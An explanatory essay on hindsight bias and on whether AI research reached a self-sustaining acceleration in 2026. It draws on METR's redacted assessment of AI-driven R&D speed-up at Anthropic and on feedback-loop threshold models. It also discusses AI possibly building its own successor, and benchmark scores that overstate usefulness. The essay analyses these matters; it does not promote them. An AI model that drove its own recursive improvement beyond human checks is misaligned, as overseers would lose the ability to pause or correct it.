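Once people know how events turned out, they tend to think the outcome was foreseeable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) with more than 360 Israeli students. Each read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing more. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so three of the four were misinformed. The students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

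Learning that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who were not told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent and of a Gurkha victory at 21 per cent. Those who believed the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 per cent, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent. The outcome students read about also affected how relevant they found the evidence. On a seven-point scale, students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

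Some of this gap could be sensible, since an outcome does carry information about how likely it was. Fischhoff addressed that objection in two further experiments. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He asked 94 others to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. The students could not put the knowledge aside, and they assumed that others had foreseen what they saw only afterwards. In a separate study with Ruth Beyth, people recorded predictions before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

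Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The preprint *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) reported that the original result did not replicate well, and a 2024 study by Pinto found no significant difference. Hundreds of other studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to terrorist attacks, make it unlikely that the bias is an illusion, but the size of Fischhoff's effect is less certain.

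By his figures, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. An event to which informed people would have given a one in five chance would then seem to have had a one in three chance. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, which is a problem for claims about turning points because the ones people argue over are usually surprises. A historian who knows that English growth lasted will find the printing press and the merchant fleets of 1600 very relevant, and may overlook similar developments in places where growth faded.

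The best protection against hindsight bias is a record from before the event, such as the forecasts that Eli Lifland published during 2026. Anyone who reads the first of these forecasts will find it hard to claim that the last was obvious all along.

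## Has AI development already passed a tipping point?

Anyone who says that AI development has passed a tipping point is claiming that progress has sped up, that AI caused the speed-up, and that the feedback now sustains itself. Test results support the claim that progress has sped up fairly well. The case that AI caused most of the speed-up depends largely on company data that outsiders cannot see. Nobody has yet published good evidence that the feedback sustains itself.

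### The break of 2024

AI progress had already sped up once before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a stricter test of four measures of capability. The researchers fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The researchers attribute it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

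Growth in METR's measure of the longest task that AI can complete also sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on the start date of the fit. METR published these doubling times in January 2026.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting a fit later excludes the slow early years but also leaves fewer models, so each one affects the result more. Estimates for single models can also be very uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, too late for these fits. METR estimated that it could complete 12-hour tasks, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At 89 days per doubling, that interval covers almost eleven months of progress. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.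 Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

Reasoning models also show that a change of method can raise the pace for a long time. Companies had spent little on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces these models, so they could increase that spending very quickly, but only until it takes up a large share of their chips. Even so, progress can be faster for a year or even two without AI having done the research. In Epoch AI's figures up to September 2026, the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, so progress in publicly available models sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

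### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence for a later break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's list of the data, reproduced by Mowshowitz, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic and training efficiency, staff numbers, computing power by type of training, counts of merged code, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

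In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept only the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

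Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but nobody outside the company can check whether the cuts went further than it required. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It had reasons both to emphasize and to downplay its progress, since fast progress attracts investors but reaching a safety threshold commits the company to precautions.

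METR's main estimates measure different things.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 (judgement) |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80% | Very uncertain |

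A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its old pace, in the year to October 2026. METR writes that it would not be surprised if the true overall pace were closer to 1.3 or 3. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the benchmark index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR does not take payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's staff helped with the data and analysis, so the study's conclusions were independent but its data was not.

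### Did progress really speed up again?

The break at Anthropic was hard to see in its publicly available models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its models and estimated a gain of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above that line, or less than a month of progress, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, a leading model should have been about 6.8 points above the line half a year later. Mythos Preview therefore fitted a doubling quite well, but it fitted a single jump just as well.

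Results from three later models could distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper trend, but Anthropic had not released them. Anthropic finished training these systems, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

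This makes the evidence for a faster trend better, but harder for outsiders to check. It also means Epoch AI's steady public trend does not contradict METR's results. The two organisations measured different sets of models, and a company can have models more capable than any public one for months before releasing them.

If METR or Anthropic chose October 2025 as the break because the line seemed to bend there, the gap between the two slopes will look somewhat larger than it is. Picking the best of many possible change points exaggerates the change. The speed-up would disappear altogether only if the bend were due to chance. The interval starts at 1.5, so there could still be a speed-up even if the estimate is somewhat exaggerated.

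METR says it may also have overestimated the change because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company starts 10 points behind rivals who gain 14 points a year and catches up within a year, it gains 24 points, 1.7 times the rivals' rate, even though the frontier has not sped up. But catching up cannot explain progress beyond the frontier, and Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the three internal models are better than any the public has seen. A slow start can therefore explain part of the break, but probably not the most recent part.

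The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. In March 2026 METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Scores can therefore exaggerate how useful a model is. This would create a false acceleration only if the exaggeration grew over time, which could happen if Anthropic trained its newer models more heavily on problems that resemble the tests. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months.

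Counting discoveries would avoid the problem of tidy tests. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had made them more frequent. Public records come late and leave out whatever companies keep secret, so an unchanged rate would not rule out a speed-up inside Anthropic, but it would be a reason to doubt that faster progress on tests had yet changed much elsewhere.

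### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

Anthropic has used more and more computing power for years, and the old trend already includes that growth, so compute could explain a break from the trend only if it had started growing faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That conclusion doesn't cover the chips used for experiments and AI agents, and a company could speed up its research by buying many more of those. Such a speed-up would come through AI, but it would not sustain itself because it would depend on faster spending.

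Rodriguez summarises the argument that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but could not explain why it lasted. The break of 2024 weakens this argument, because reasoning models kept the pace high for well over a year. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It claims that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now, which would mean that AI's contribution grew as the effect of the other causes faded. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80 per cent.

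If the company's pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80 per cent share of that is 0.72. Without AI the company would still be moving at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI multiplies its progress by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation gives the following results for the rest of METR's range and for a smaller AI share.

| Overall speed-up | AI's own multiplier, if it caused 80% | AI's own multiplier, if it caused 50% |
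|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Whether Anthropic has reached its safety threshold of two years' progress in one depends on how much of the speed-up counts. The full speed-up of 1.9 times is effectively a doubling, given the uncertainty. If only AI's contribution counts, METR's best estimates put the company somewhat short of the threshold.

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Even accurate answers would be compatible with METR's estimate, since making two-fifths of the company's work 12 times faster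 and leaving the rest unchanged would make the whole only 1.6 times faster.

Self-reports also depend on the question. In the survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. When asked the same question about value for different dates, respondents answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. This suggests a growing effect, though people are poor judges of how productive they were a year ago.

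The argument from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code doesn't rely on people's own sense of how productive they are, but it does rely on assumptions. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and notes that others at METR disagree with him. The result also depends on how much code matters to research. In a common economic model, where output is a weighted product of code and other work, an eightfold increase in code doubles output if code has a weight of one-third, but raises it by about half if the weight is one-fifth. If AI writes longer programs than people did, both figures are too high.

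None of this evidence would be convincing alone, but together the surveys, the merged code and the lack of an obvious rival explanation make it likely that AI caused a large part of the speed-up. The figure of 80 per cent is METR's judgement, and the true share could be very different without contradicting anything Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

A doubled pace can come from a loop that will fade, one that will level off or one that has passed the threshold p × λ/β = 1. In a simple model, these are hard to tell apart after one year. As before, staff and chips triple every year, λ and β both equal 1, and a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by p per cent. The model assumes that AI contributed nothing to the loop until October 2025, when p jumped to a fixed value. The table gives the pace as a multiple of the pace before the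 jump.

| p from October 2025 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 (threshold) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |

If the pace doubles after one year, p is 0.75, which is below the threshold, and the pace would eventually level off at four times its old level. METR's high figure of 3 puts p exactly at the threshold, and its low figure of 1.3 puts p at about 0.35.

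But AI's role probably grew during the year. If p instead rose steadily from zero, it would need to have reached about 1.3 by October 2026, well past the threshold, to double the pace. The pace responds slowly, so a loop that has only recently become strong has not yet had its full effect. If AI's own multiplier is 1.6, a steadily rising p would have reached about 0.95, just short of the threshold. The same measurement can therefore fit a value of p above or below the threshold, depending on when AI became useful and how much of the speed-up it caused. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would weaken the feedback as it continued.

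METR looked for such shortages and saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its understanding of several possible limits changed as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of them. The absence of a shortage would also not show that the loop sustains itself, because a weak loop would level off even with plenty of chips.

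METR concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, which is a weaker claim than some reactions to its report suggested. People told METR that AI still mainly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. These limits make an imminent runaway less likely but do not rule it out, because the loop could cross its threshold while people still did much of the work.

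Whether the loop will persist is a separate open question, since Anthropic could still interrupt it. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check either measure, because they saw neither the original date nor the research. But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the original prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

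If the company kept these commitments, that would show that people can still slow the work, but not what would happen after the pause. A company that restarted with the same models and chips might soon return to its faster pace, as a system would after a small disturbance. Testing whether the change persists would require taking AI assistance away for much longer, or making it far more expensive.

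### How the verdicts changed during 2026

At the beginning of the year, few people who studied the question thought AI research was close to running by itself. In February a simple model by METR's Thomas Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. After Mythos appeared in the spring, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell.

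One of Todd's preferred explanations was that Anthropic had brought future progress forward by training an unusually large model, Mythos. It cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as big. A company cannot keep multiplying the size of its models at that rate. Todd also considered the possibility that AI was learning general skills that would speed up progress on tests of independent work. He doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast, though he didn't rule it out.

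In August Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but said it did not believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because models were approaching the maximum score on its most concrete tests. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, a lower bound that is below the twofold threshold but does not rule out its having been reached.

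On 5 November, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which revisited the August verdict. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, they also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, from her reading of the new report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

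Anthropic's own position changed within days. In its amended prospectus, it had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

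Zinner points out that the two documents can both be right, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But a threshold that a company can meet based on a forecast is no longer a plain measurement. This is better for safety, since the company can act before the model exists, but it makes a tipping point harder to date, because 10 November is the date of a decision, not of a change in the research.

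The reversal also looks larger than it was. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7, and METR's was 1.9 with newer models included. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so almost the same evidence can be described as "not yet twice as fast" or "about twice as fast", and a small revision near the threshold of two can change the conclusion.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering its speed and its position relative to the threshold. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The analysis would be most useful if it included the evidence for AI's share of the speed-up, which METR could not publish.

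Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the index will keep rising as it has and that leading more of the work will translate into faster progress. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, said that now was the time to prepare. Preparing does not require settling whether the loop has crossed its threshold.

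### Has the singularity arrived?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman have gone further than METR or Anthropic and claimed that the singularity has arrived. The term usually means a point beyond which AI changes the world too fast for people to predict what follows. Altman wrote as early as June 2025 that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape.

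The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared the singularity to an event horizon that people might cross without noticing. The comparison fits cases like Arthur's market, where the threshold comes before any visible effect. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing special at the event horizon, but a physicist who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where it was. For AI research, the corresponding quantities are p, λ and β, and nobody has measured them well enough to calculate where the threshold is.

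Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that the singularity is undefined. This is a serious problem for Musk's and Altman's claim, because whether it is true depends on what they mean. If they mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, METR's report supports them for one company. If they mean that the acceleration now sustains itself, the evidence is inconclusive so far. If they mean that change has already become too fast to predict, the evidence is against them, because researchers still make forecasts and check them every few months.

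The claim is even harder to test if nobody notices the event horizon being crossed, because the world would look the same just before and just after. Musk and Altman could make it testable by saying how fast they expect AI to improve over the next year if staff and computing power grow no faster than before, and what result would show they were wrong.
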